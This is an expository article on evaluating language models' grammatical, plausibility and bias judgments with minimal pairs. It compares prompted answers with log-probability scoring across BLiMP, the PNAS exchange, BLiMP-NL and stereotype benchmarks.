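Including three examples in the prompt raised the two stronger models' scores from below 80% to about 95% or higher, a larger gain than any other prompt produced. Some of GPT-4o's gain may come from how the test sets were selected. They were chosen because GPT-4o scored low on them, and sets chosen that way tend to score higher when measured again, whatever the prompt. That can't account for a rise of 16 points, and Sonnet, whose scores weren't used in the selection, gained even more.

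The examples and the rule also change what the test measures. BLiMP generates all the pairs in a set from one pattern, so three labelled pairs show the model what distinguishes the good sentence from the bad one in the rest. Scheinberg and colleagues say that many sets then become solvable by surface similarity. Explaining the rule tests whether the model can apply it, not whether it had already learned it. The content of the explanation matters, since GPT-4o scored 90% with the right explanation, about 78% with a collection of explanations for all the sets, and about 76% with an explanation of an unrelated construction. To test what the model already knows, a tester could take the worked examples from other constructions, which would show the model what kind of judgment to make and how to answer without giving away the rule.

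The paper claims that explaining the rule works far better than examples for small models, but the figures it compares match its results for the rule combined with reasoning. With the rule alone, Haiku scored 67.3%, below the 73.6% it reached with three examples.

Reasoning by itself had mixed effects. It raised Haiku by 11 points and GPT-4o by 7, left Sonnet almost unchanged and lowered GPT-3.5 by 5. Sonnet's average conceals a fall from 80% to 71% on one group of constructions with question words. Scheinberg and colleagues trace some of the errors to a habit of paraphrasing. Sonnet had to choose between these sentences:

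- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- \*A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

"Ever" needs "only" to apply to the whole subject, as it does in the first sentence. Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, found "only" and "ever" in each, labeled both grammatical and picked the second as clearer. The paraphrases kept the rough meaning but lost the position of "only", which the pair was testing. When given the rule, Sonnet compared the positions and chose correctly.

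None of these models had the extended thinking that many models in 2026 use before replying. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied models with this ability on a different kind of judgment, how they interpret "some" and "or". People who hear "Some of the guests left" usually conclude that others stayed, though the sentence is literally true if everyone left. Thinking before answering moved most of the tested models towards the literal reading of at least one of the two words, while other kinds of inference changed differently. Reasoning can therefore change the standard a model applies, as well as how carefully it applies that standard. It might similarly lead a model in a grammar test to judge by textbook rules instead of by how a sentence sounds, but this is a guess because the study did not test grammaticality.

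### Current commercial models

Tang and Qu tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna through their APIs. Each request contained twelve pairs, and the models had to return only the numbers of the better sentences. In a separate run, the models rated single sentences from 1 to 5, and the two sentences of a pair never appeared in the same request.

On the 348 BLiMP pairs with human judgments, a majority vote of the three models' forced choices matched the intended label 98.3% of the time. The individual results on 756 Dutch pairs, worked out from the number of pairs on which each model failed to prefer the intended sentence, were also high:

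| Model | Forced choice | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.2% | 83.3% |

Forced choice did better in Tang and Qu's tests, whereas Ide and colleagues found it worse than single-sentence questions. Tang and Qu's models are newer and may have less trouble with labels. The scoring also differs. With only five ratings to choose from, a model will often give both sentences the same one, and Tang and Qu counted a tie against the model. Ide and colleagues used the share of "Yes", a continuous number that almost never ties. Tang and Qu's result is a reason to prefer forced choice when the tester can read only written answers, but it gives little evidence about which method is better when probabilities are available.

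There are some reasons for caution about the high scores. Tang and Qu showed the models each pair in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position could have helped on some pairs and hurt on others. BLiMP has also been public since 2020, so the models may have seen its sentences with their labels. Without string log-probabilities for these three models, we also can't tell whether their answers still disagree with their probabilities.

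Tang and Qu compared the commercial models' answers with the log-probabilities of ten open models that have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using English and Quebec French pairs where most human judges agreed with the label. The open models' accuracy was 27 to 31 points lower on the pairs that a commercial model got wrong in the forced choice than on the rest. Nearly all of these pairs were French. In one, 92% of judges preferred "Les copinages" ("the cronyism") to the English loan "Les plugs", but most of the commercial results and eight of the ten open models favored "Les plugs". Tang and Qu suggest that all these models learn from similar text, though their data can't confirm it. If they are right, a better prompt won't remove such errors, because what the models have learned differs from what the speakers say.

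### Recovering probabilities by repeated sampling

In-template scoring needs the same access to a model as the raw sum. The share of "Yes" can also be computed with an API that returns probabilities only for generated text. Hsiao found that GPT's API still returned those probabilities. But if the API lists only the most probable tokens, it may leave out "No" when the model is confident in "Yes", and the tester learns only that the share of "Yes" is high.

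If an API returns no probabilities, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This requires a temperature of 1, at which the model samples each token according to its probability. At temperature 0, which Tang and Qu used, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating the question adds almost no information.

Suppose the true shares of "Yes" are 0.90 for the good sentence and 0.75 for the bad one. With 20 answers for each sentence, the good one will have more "Yes" answers about 85% of the time. With 100 answers each, it almost always will. But 100 answers per sentence for the whole of BLiMP would take 13.4 million requests, so sampling that many is practical only for small test sets.

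Sampling works poorly when the model almost always gives the same answer. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.999 for one sentence and 0.990 for the other, all 100 answers will be "Yes" for both sentences in about a third of attempts. The counts then tie, even though the probabilities hidden by the API would rank the pair correctly. A forced choice usually makes better use of the same number of requests because the model compares the two sentences directly.

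The log-probability of a whole sentence is impractical to estimate by sampling. The example about the keys and the cabinet had a probability of about 8 in 100 billion, so a tester would expect to generate it about once in 12.5 billion attempts. The probability of a single word is easier to estimate. If the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 10% of the time and "is" 4% of the time, then 1,000 continuations will contain about 100 of the first and 40 of the second. This works only for pairs that share a beginning and differ at one word. A chat model also has to be told to continue the text instead of replying to it, so the result again depends on a prompt.

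*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) collected five ratings of every item from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. The study concerns how acceptable conditional sentences sound, not their grammar. It reports the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a model always repeats its rating. With the plain prompt, the correlation for acceptability ratings was 0.75 for the smaller Llama and at least 0.92 for the larger Llama and the smaller Qwen. Repeated ratings therefore varied little compared with the differences between items. But the two sentences of a minimal pair can be much closer in rating than two unrelated items, so a model with a high correlation may still rank some pairs differently from one attempt to the next.

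For a model that reasons before it answers, repeated sampling is more than a substitute for missing probabilities. By the time such a model reaches its answer, the reasoning has usually settled the matter, and the chosen label may have a probability near 1 even if another attempt would have ended with the other label. The probability of an answer is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written:

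P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

One attempt shows only one term of this sum, even if the API returns token probabilities. If a model picks the good sentence in seven of ten attempts, 70% is a rough estimate of the whole sum. The tester should split the attempts evenly between the two orders of the sentences. Babarytskyi and colleagues found open models that chose by position on nearly every pair, and repeating the test in a single order would not reveal this.

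## Which reading allows a fair comparison with human judges?

A model that does well on minimal pairs may still judge sentences quite differently from people. Two groups of researchers argued about this in *PNAS* in 2023 and 2024. Both tested two of the same models on the same 80 sentences. The group that used prompts found accuracy close to guessing, while the group that used log-probabilities found that the models agreed with people.

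### The 2023 experiment

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT as it was in February 2023. The 80 sentences covered eight phenomena: agreement, reflexive pronouns, clauses nested inside clauses (centre embedding), comparatives, superfluous pronouns, words like "ever", the order of adjectives and the order of adverbs. Each phenomenon had five good and five bad sentences. Here are four of the bad ones, some of them shortened:

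- \*The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves.
- \*The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen.
- \*Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did.
- \*The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism.

The sentence about the trophy lacks a verb to go with "athlete". The sentence about Sandra's sister sounds fine at first, but it compares a number of couples with a single person. In the last sentence, "no" is in the wrong place to allow "ever".

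Dentella and colleagues asked each model about each sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model. They also recruited 80 native speakers, ten for each phenomenon. Each person judged the ten sentences of one phenomenon ten times each, in random order, pressing C for correct or N for not correct.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Accuracy on good sentences | Accuracy on bad sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
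| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |

The last two columns follow from the other two, because half of the sentences were good. No model did better than chance on the bad sentences. People were about as accurate as the models on good sentences and far more accurate on bad ones.

The leaning towards "Yes" explains only part of the low accuracy. Dentella and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a judge tells good sentences from bad, whichever answer the judge leans towards. The theory assumes that each sentence leaves an impression of how good it is, and that the judge says "yes" when the impression is above some cut-off. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad sentences, in standard deviations. For the models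 it was about 0.63. Putting the cut-off halfway between the two averages removes the leaning and gives an accuracy of about 62%, only about five percentage points more than the models achieved.

The models were also less stable than people. When a sentence was repeated, their answer differed from the previous one roughly a fifth of the time. People changed their answers less often, especially on bad sentences, and became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues had expected the models to be at least as stable as people, since a model doesn't get tired or distracted.

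This part of the comparison is weak evidence about grammar. The researchers used default settings, at which such models normally draw each answer at random according to its probability. A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.87 every time would change its answer about 23% of the time. At temperature 0 it would almost never change its answer, even though its underlying probabilities would be the same. People could also rely on memory, since they typically finished in about nine minutes and could recognise a sentence and repeat their earlier answer. A model can only do that if its earlier answers are still in the text it receives.

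### The same sentences as minimal pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. They then compared the summed log-probabilities that the two davinci models gave to the sentences in each pair.

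Accuracy was at or near 100% for seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, on which people in the 2023 study also scored slightly below chance, at 47.1%. The two failures may have different causes. Correcting the sentence about the trophy requires adding a verb such as "won", so the good sentence is longer, and the extra word lowers its raw summed log-probability. People probably fail because they lose track of how many verbs the sentence needs.

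Hu and colleagues also subtracted the surprisal of each sentence's counterpart from the sentence's own surprisal, and correlated the difference with the share of people who had accepted the sentence. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so more people tended to accept sentences that had lower surprisal relative to their counterparts.

Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025), in *BLiMP-NL*, find this comparison odd, because people's answers can't depend on a counterpart they never saw. They believe it inflates the correlation, and an invented example shows how. Suppose people accept good sentences 85% of the time on average and bad ones 35% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each group, and a model gives the good sentence of every pair a higher probability by exactly the same margin. The correlation is then −0.78, even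 though the margins contain no information about which bad sentences people tolerate or which good ones they dislike. A correlation of −0.74 is therefore good evidence that the models and people agree on which sentences are good, but weak evidence for Hu and colleagues' claim that the probabilities predict the finer differences in people's answers.

Their criticism of the labels is more convincing. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's errors mostly to things like fatigue and slips of the finger, though they allowed for some variation between speakers. But 43% of people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the 2023 study counts as ungrammatical. On the reflexive pronouns, one group of people followed the labels and the other accepted every sentence, perhaps because they use "themselves" for one person. Fatigue is unlikely to have affected only the second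 group.

Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer in any form. They therefore repeated the prompting with the instruction people had seen, which was to respond with C or N. The bias towards "correct" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002, but both davinci models still performed close to chance, as expected from the low d′. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were more accurate than people by the 2023 study's own labels.

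### The reply

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) responded in *Reply to Hu et al*, which *PNAS* printed with the letter in August 2024. They had already published a longer version in April, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). They object mainly to a double standard, in which people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank the two sentences of a pair.

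To make the comparison fair, Leivada and colleagues looked for a cut-off in surprisal that would separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the 59% and 56% from the original prompts. They repeated this with the 13 open models that Hu and Frank had tested, on the same material and on BLiMP, and got between 55% and 61%. They argue that without a cut-off it is unclear whether probabilities reflect any knowledge of grammar.

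No one disputes the figures, but a probability cut-off sets models a different task from the one people did. People accept many sentences that hardly anyone would say, so they don't judge by whether a sentence is probable enough. Even a model that captured the grammar perfectly would probably fail the cut-off test, because a sentence's probability also depends on what it says.

The complaint about pairs is stronger. A forced choice is easier than judging single sentences, even for a judge with exactly the same ability, and signal detection theory gives the size of the difference:

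single-sentence accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The first formula applies to a judge who favours neither answer. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) report in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that people judged 76.1% of single sentences correctly on four of the eight phenomena. If they favoured neither answer, that corresponds to about 84% in a forced choice. The true gain with minimal pairs is probably larger, since the words that the two sentences share affect both impressions alike. Comparing the models' near-perfect pair scores with people's single-sentence scores therefore doesn't show that the models know English grammar better than people do. Hu and colleagues don't claim this for the pairs, but they call the models' abilities "human-like" without having given people the pairs.

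Leivada and colleagues also suggest that models may assign higher probability to grammatical sentences because such sentences are more common in the training data. The exact test sentences are unlikely to be common, since few people write about a restaurant hiring an athlete, but a model could rely on short word sequences that are common in grammatical sentences. A simple check is to run the pairs through a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues did this with their Dutch pairs, and the model did well on a few phenomena, so success on those doesn't require a grasp of sentence structure. No paper in the *PNAS* exchange reports such a baseline for the 80 English pairs.

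They also object to the scoring of the repeated prompts. Some replies from the davinci models were neither C nor N, such as a sentence about a teacher and the Civil War. Hu and colleagues excluded that reply and counted another as correct because it happened to end in "C". If such replies count as wrong, people score higher than both davinci models. This changes little, since Hu and colleagues had already described those two models as close to chance. A more serious objection is that the 80 sentences had been online for some time before the tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so those models may have been trained on them.

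### Which human task matches which reading

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a human task with a model reading that doesn't correspond to it. Linguists mainly collect judgments by asking people to give a yes or no for one sentence, rate one sentence, or choose between two. The table also includes two other measures that researchers can take from people.

| Human measure | Closest reading of a model | Main difficulty |
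|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Written answer to the same question, or the share of "Yes" | A leaning towards one answer lowers accuracy |
| Rating on a scale | Written rating on the same scale, or a normalised score such as SLOR | People and models use scales differently |
| Forced choice | Log-probability comparison, or a forced-choice prompt in both orders | Hides whether the judge would accept both sentences or neither |
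| Difference between two separate ratings | Difference between the two log-probabilities | Needs many raters, because the errors in both ratings add up |
| Reading time per word | Surprisal of each word | Reading times vary a lot for other reasons |

Of the three judgment tasks, only forced choice has a natural counterpart in raw log-probabilities. BLiMP's human figures come from this task, so the 88.6% for individual judges is a fair benchmark for a model's log-probability accuracy. Forced choice and log-probability comparison both select one sentence from the same pair, though critics are right that people are asked a question and the model is not.

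With yes-or-no answers, it also matters whether one compares a model with a person or a group. If half of a group accepts a sentence, everyone may be unsure about it, or half may always accept it and the other half always reject it. The reflexive pronouns in the 2023 study look more like the second case. A model trained on text by both kinds of speaker might give "Yes" a probability of 0.5, which would match the group's average but not the judgment of any one member.

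Ratings don't force people to choose between two categories, but one person may use the whole scale and another only the top half. Researchers therefore usually convert each person's ratings to standard scores, which express each rating as a distance from that person's average. Testers can do the same with a model's ratings.

### Ratings from Dutch speakers

The Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL allows several of these comparisons on the same material. It has 8,400 pairs in 84 sets, covering 22 phenomena. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues wrote ten pairs for each set by hand, had GPT-3.5 Turbo produce the other 90 from those, and checked and corrected the results. In each pair, the word or phrase at which the bad sentence becomes ungrammatical also occurs in the good sentence, so its frequency can't decide the comparison.

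Native speakers then rated the sentences in 756 handwritten pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw only one sentence from any pair. Raters read each sentence one word at a time and were told to imagine a native speaker they knew well, such as a close friend, saying it. Good sentences received about 20 ratings each and bad ones about 10.

For every phenomenon, people rated the good sentences significantly higher than the bad ones. But average ratings across phenomena ranged from about 2 to 6 for bad sentences and from about 4 to 7 for good ones, so people rate some bad sentences above good sentences that test a different phenomenon. Leivada and colleagues want probabilities to show a clean cut-off between good and bad sentences. Human ratings don't show one either, though they probably come much closer than probabilities do.

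Speakers' ratings differed least for sentences like "Which books has Joris stored without really inspecting them?" Dutch grammars require the word for "them", but speakers rated the version without it almost as highly. The language models also did worst on these pairs. Their weak preference resembles that of the speakers, even though the textbook labels count them as wrong. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues advise leaving the construction out of tests of textbook grammar, because the "bad" sentences may not be bad.

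They compared the ratings with SLOR scores from a Dutch version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, one of the best models on the pairs. The correlation was 0.68 when they used the method from the *PNAS* letter, which compares a difference between model scores with a single human rating. Among bad sentences alone, the correlation between SLOR and the ratings was very weak, though still significant. When they averaged the rating difference and the SLOR difference for each phenomenon, the two correlated at 0.49 across the 22 phenomena. This last comparison is the fairest because both sides are differences. The SLOR differences account for about a quarter of the variation in the rating differences, so the model captures some, but not most, of what makes one kind of error sound worse than another.

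Prompting gave poor results when Suijkerbuijk and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Asked which sentence of a pair was grammatically correct, the best model, the Dutch GEITje 7B chat, was right 68% of the time, compared with 90% by log-probability. Asked for ratings from 1 to 7, the models mostly gave both sentences of a pair the same score, usually 4 or 7. Even the rating task differed slightly from the one people did, because the models had to rate how grammatical a sentence was, while people rated how good it sounded.

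BLiMP-NL also includes reading times, because people pressed a key to see each new word. Leivada and colleagues point out that nobody can read probabilities directly from a human mind, so comparing people with a model's probabilities requires some other measure. Reading time is one, and it doesn't depend on an explicit judgment. People generally read the grammatical sentences faster around the point where the ungrammatical ones went wrong, but the difference wasn't significant for every phenomenon. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues suspect that rating every sentence made people expect errors, which would have made the errors less surprising. They have not yet compared the reading times with the models' surprisal.

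### The same task, or a suitable task for each?

Dentella and colleagues defend giving people and models the same task. They argue that if someone claims a model has human-like language abilities, any task that suits people should suit the model, apart from physical limits. They see a paradox in calling models human-like because their probabilities match human judgments, while saying that a question people answer easily is the wrong way to test models.

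*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against this bias, which it describes as holding models to human standards without good reason and refusing to accept that real competence could take a different form from ours. On this view, as on Hu and Frank's, the demands of a human test can hide a model's ability.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. To show that a model judges sentences as people do, researchers have to ask it for judgments, using the same task they give people. To show that a model has learned a grammatical distinction, they can use any task that reveals the distinction, and they need people only to check the labels. Each side in *PNAS* claimed more than its method supports. Dentella and colleagues concluded from wrong answers that the models are "not sensitive to the violations", but the minimal-pair results contradict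 this for most of the phenomena. Hu and colleagues concluded from correct rankings that the models generalise in a human-like way, although the same two models scored close to chance on the question put to people.

Using the same wording for people and models also doesn't guarantee that they do the same task. The 2023 study checked people's attention with two easy sentences, "The new door is red" and "\*Red is new door the", and dropped 14 people who got either wrong. This check is sensible with paid volunteers, but it also removes anyone who misunderstood the question. The study did not check the models this way. A tester could give models the same easy sentences and report results separately for those that pass, since a model that accepts "Red is new door the" is probably not doing the intended task.

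Leivada and colleagues reply that judging sentences is extremely easy for people, so the question can't be very demanding. This is true for ordinary sentences, but people got 76.1% right on the four phenomena and less than half right on centre embedding, which suggests that they find these particular sentences hard. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgments also depend on whether they see contrasting sentences singly or together, but add that people remain consistent in either format and models don't. Testing both people and models on single sentences and on pairs would show how much each gains from the comparison.

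### Do newer models change the result?

In September 2023, Dentella and colleagues repeated their test with Google's Bard and with GPT-4 in ChatGPT, using the four phenomena that had been hard for the earlier models: reflexive pronouns, centre embedding, comparatives and words like "ever". The human judges were those from the first study.

| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all sentences | 80.3% | 76.1% |
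| Answers that differ from the previous one | 12.5% | 9.6% |

GPT-4 judged 93.5% of the good sentences correctly, which implies an accuracy of about 67% on the bad ones. It did better than people on the good sentences but worse on the bad ones. Bard and the older ChatGPT still performed no better than chance on the bad sentences. Dentella and colleagues conclude that larger models do better but still aren't sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are.

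The remaining gap is small and depends partly on the measure. When they counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, GPT-4 and people no longer differed significantly in accuracy. The evidence for an effect of size is also weak. They put GPT-4 at 1.5 trillion parameters, but OpenAI's technical report gives no figure, and the three models differ in much besides size. They also point out that GPT-4's training data may have included the sentences.

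*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (May 2025) avoided that problem by using new sentences. It starts from seven sentences in a different paper by Dentella and other colleagues, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had failed to give the intended judgments. The researchers put the seven sentences to people for the first time. People disagreed with the intended answer on six of them, and on five their judgments matched the models'. The seventh was "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack", which people correctly rejected. GPT-4o then rated new sentences of the same types from 1 to 7, once with the instructions that people had received and once in the role of a professional linguist. Its judgment differed from the older models' on only one type, where it detected an agreement error that they had missed. Seven sentences are very few, but they show that a model's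 answer can match ordinary speakers' judgment even when a linguist's label marks it wrong, so researchers need human answers to the same items before they can call a model's errors inhuman.

Another option is to compare the patterns in human and model judgments. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) looks at questions in which the question word is far from the verb it belongs to. How acceptable people find such a question depends on its information structure, meaning which parts of the sentence are the main point and which are background. GPT-4's judgments showed the same relationship. A bias towards answering "Yes" is a less likely explanation for this than it would be for high accuracy, because a uniform bias would not produce the relationship.

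Results in English may not carry over to other languages. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 typically rated grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. GPT-4 scored 83% in English but 29% in Norwegian on a construction in which a question word belongs to both halves of a sentence joined by "and". On word-order inversion, it scored 100% in English and 78% in Norwegian.

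The commercial models that Tang and Qu tested in 2026 did far better on Dutch than the chat models in BLiMP-NL, scoring at least 92% in the forced choice. Tang and Qu's 756 Dutch pairs appear to be the ones that people had rated. So although prompting worked poorly for Dutch with models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, it no longer does. But their scoring only requires a model to rank the good sentence above the bad one, even when it rates them separately. In 2023 the models failed because they accepted too many bad sentences. A model that still did this would pass Tang and Qu's test if it rated a bad sentence 4 and its good counterpart 5.

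## Does the same advice hold for pairs about plausibility or social bias?

Testers also build minimal pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" test whether a model knows what usually happens. "He is good at maths" and "She is good at maths" test whether it has picked up a stereotype. Neither sentence contains an error, so the error rate drops out of the formula for string probability and only the messages remain:

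log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

The advice about length, word frequency and tokenisation still applies to pairs about plausibility or social bias, but the advice to match the messages does not. These pairs are meant to measure the difference in message probability, which would confound a grammar test.

Message probability isn't quite the same as plausibility, because people don't write about everything that happens. Suppose white sheep are 50 times as common as black ones, but people are 100 times as likely to mention a sheep's colour when it is black. "The sheep was black" is then twice as probable as "The sheep was white". In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) call this reporter bias and test how well log-probabilities track plausibility despite it.

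### Ordinary events against odd ones

Kauf and colleagues used two sets of pairs. The first has 391 items, each made by swapping the two nouns of an ordinary sentence. If one noun is a thing, the swap gives an impossible event ("The laptop bought the teacher"). If both are people, the event is only unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"). Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so word frequency can't decide the comparison. The second set has 395 items in which only the last noun changes, as in the example with the award and the battle.

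They scored the pairs by summed log-probability in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Pairs | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Falcon base | Falcon tuned | MPT base | MPT tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped, impossible | 95 | 93 | 97 | 94 | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Swapped, unlikely | 82 | 73 | 79 | 74 | 71 | 71 | 95 |
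| Last noun changed | 91 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 99 |

The figures for people compare average ratings, so they describe a group, and one person would probably score lower.

Prompting was much less dependable. Kauf and colleagues asked models how plausible sentences were, using a forced choice, two yes-or-no questions and a rating from 1 to 7. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance with every prompt. Mistral did better, and on the unlikely swaps its tuned version reached 84% with the forced choice, 11 points above its own log-probability score. The same model got only 61% with ratings. Log-probabilities worked in every model, but they weren't always more accurate than prompting. These are small models from 2023, and larger models have since become more accurate on grammar when asked, so the advantage of log-probabilities may not hold for current assistants.

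Instruction tuning changed the log-probability scores little, except that Mistral dropped 9 points on the unlikely swaps. Tuned models lost accuracy mainly on active sentences. But "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy was tutored by the nanny" describe the same event, so a pure measure of plausibility would score them the same. Testers can include both versions to see how much the wording affects the scores.

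Kauf and colleagues also tested sentences whose plausibility depends on context. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd alone but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". A model should give the sentence a higher probability after that context than after an unhelpful one, such as "Anna was definitely a very cute child". The critical word (here, "beak") was more probable after the helpful context in 90% to 99% of items, depending on the model, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84%. Once a model has seen "beak", it can predict the tail in either context, and some models gave the later words a higher probability after the unhelpful one. When a long ending follows the critical word, it is better to score that word (with whatever token marks its end) than the whole sentence.

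### Unlikely events against impossible ones

In all of Kauf and colleagues' pairs of isolated sentences, one event is ordinary. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, set unlikely events against impossible ones and varied whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". It can end in five ways:

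- doctor (typical)
- patient (unlikely, related)
- guest (unlikely, unrelated)
- medication (impossible, related)
- stamp (impossible, unrelated)

A model is right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among 40 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each row covers about 150 English pairs.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy |
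|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

In the last row, every model did worse than chance. Models gave "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence with "explorer" in place of "brake", presumably because brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do. In Mandarin, accuracy on this kind of pair was between 22% and 50%.

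Larger models did no better, and training made the problem worse. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got 45.8% of the pairs like "guest" and "medication" right before training, which is about chance, and 29.0% after. Its accuracy on pairs like "doctor" and "medication" rose from 42.6% to 92.3%. The model seems to have learned which words belong together better than it learned which events are possible.

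In a regression, Michaelov and colleagues found that the frequency, typicality and relatedness of both critical words all affected accuracy. Errors were more likely when the impossible word was common, but relatedness still had an effect after they controlled for frequency.

These results are a strong reason not to use log-probabilities to test whether a model can distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones, but weaker evidence that models can't distinguish them. Hardly anyone writes either sentence, and a muddled sentence about medication may well appear in text more often than a true one about a guest who discovered a cure. Prompted judgment, which Michaelov and colleagues didn't try, may suit this distinction better because you can ask the model directly whether an event could happen, provided it can answer such questions at all. The study also tested only one kind of impossible event,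 in which a nonliving thing does something only a living being can do.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) got a more favourable result in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 phrases with endings in four categories, adding one beyond impossible that they call inconceivable. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into the categories, with the inconceivable category labelled "nonsense". In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

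| Category | "Baking a cake inside ..." | Answers matching the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

They then measured the average surprisal per token of each ending in three GPT-2 models and two Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In all five, surprisal rose from each category to the next and was highest for ungrammatical endings such as "baking a cake inside grasp", even after they controlled for the frequency of the endings. A model that only counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text didn't separate the four categories, so simple counts can't explain the result. In Leivada and colleagues' sentences, nonsensical endings had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones, so the order depends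 on the violations chosen.

The two studies are compatible. Many of the improbable endings in Hu, Sosa and Ullman's study still fit their topic. An air fryer, for example, is unusual for a cake, but it belongs in a kitchen. The study didn't systematically compare unrelated but possible endings with related but impossible ones, the kind of comparison that the models tested by Michaelov and colleagues got wrong.

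Their human participants sorted impossible and inconceivable events into different categories but rated the likelihood of both near zero, with no detectable difference. The models' surprisal did separate the two categories, so a log-probability gap between two such events doesn't measure how much likelier people think one of them is.

### How to score a stereotype

The CrowS-Pairs benchmark (Nangia et al., 2020) pairs a sentence expressing a stereotype with a less stereotyped one. Neither sentence is correct, so the target is 50% rather than 100%. A model with no leaning should prefer the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs.

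The two sentences often differ in the name of a group, and some names are much more common than others. The original scoring method, which *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) also uses, tries to keep this out of the score. It is designed for masked models. The tester hides each shared word in turn, leaves the differing words visible, and adds up the log-probabilities of the shared words only:

score = Σ log P(shared word | other shared words, differing words)

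Testers of left-to-right models don't always make this adjustment. *MASCRDM* (2026), for example, adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens. If the name comes first, that sum has two parts:

log P(sentence) = log P(name) + log P(rest | name)

The second part shows what the model associates with the group, while the first mostly shows how common the name is. Suppose a model gives "He" a probability of 0.02 at the start of a sentence and "She" a probability of 0.01. It gives "is good at maths" a probability of 1 in a million after "He" and 1.5 in a million after "She". The whole sentence is still more probable with "He", by four to three, so the pair counts as a stereotyped preference even though the model associates maths more strongly with "She".

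Leaving the name's own tokens out of the sum solves this only if the stereotype comes after the name. In "The best mathematician in the class was Anna", the name comes last, so the association affects only the name's probability, and leaving out its tokens would remove the effect being measured.

Another option is to keep the group and change the description. Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *IndoBias*, do this with 544 pairs in Indonesian and three local languages, such as "Sundanese people are known as friendly/stiff in daily social interactions". The group's name can't decide the comparison, but now the frequency of "friendly" and "stiff" can. A model might prefer "friendly" for every group. To find out, the tester can add the same pair of sentences about a second group and subtract one preference from the other:

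[log P(friendly | group 1) − log P(stiff | group 1)] − [log P(friendly | group 2) − log P(stiff | group 2)]

If "friendly" is 30 times as probable as "stiff" for both groups, the result is zero. The model then favours a common or polite word regardless of group.

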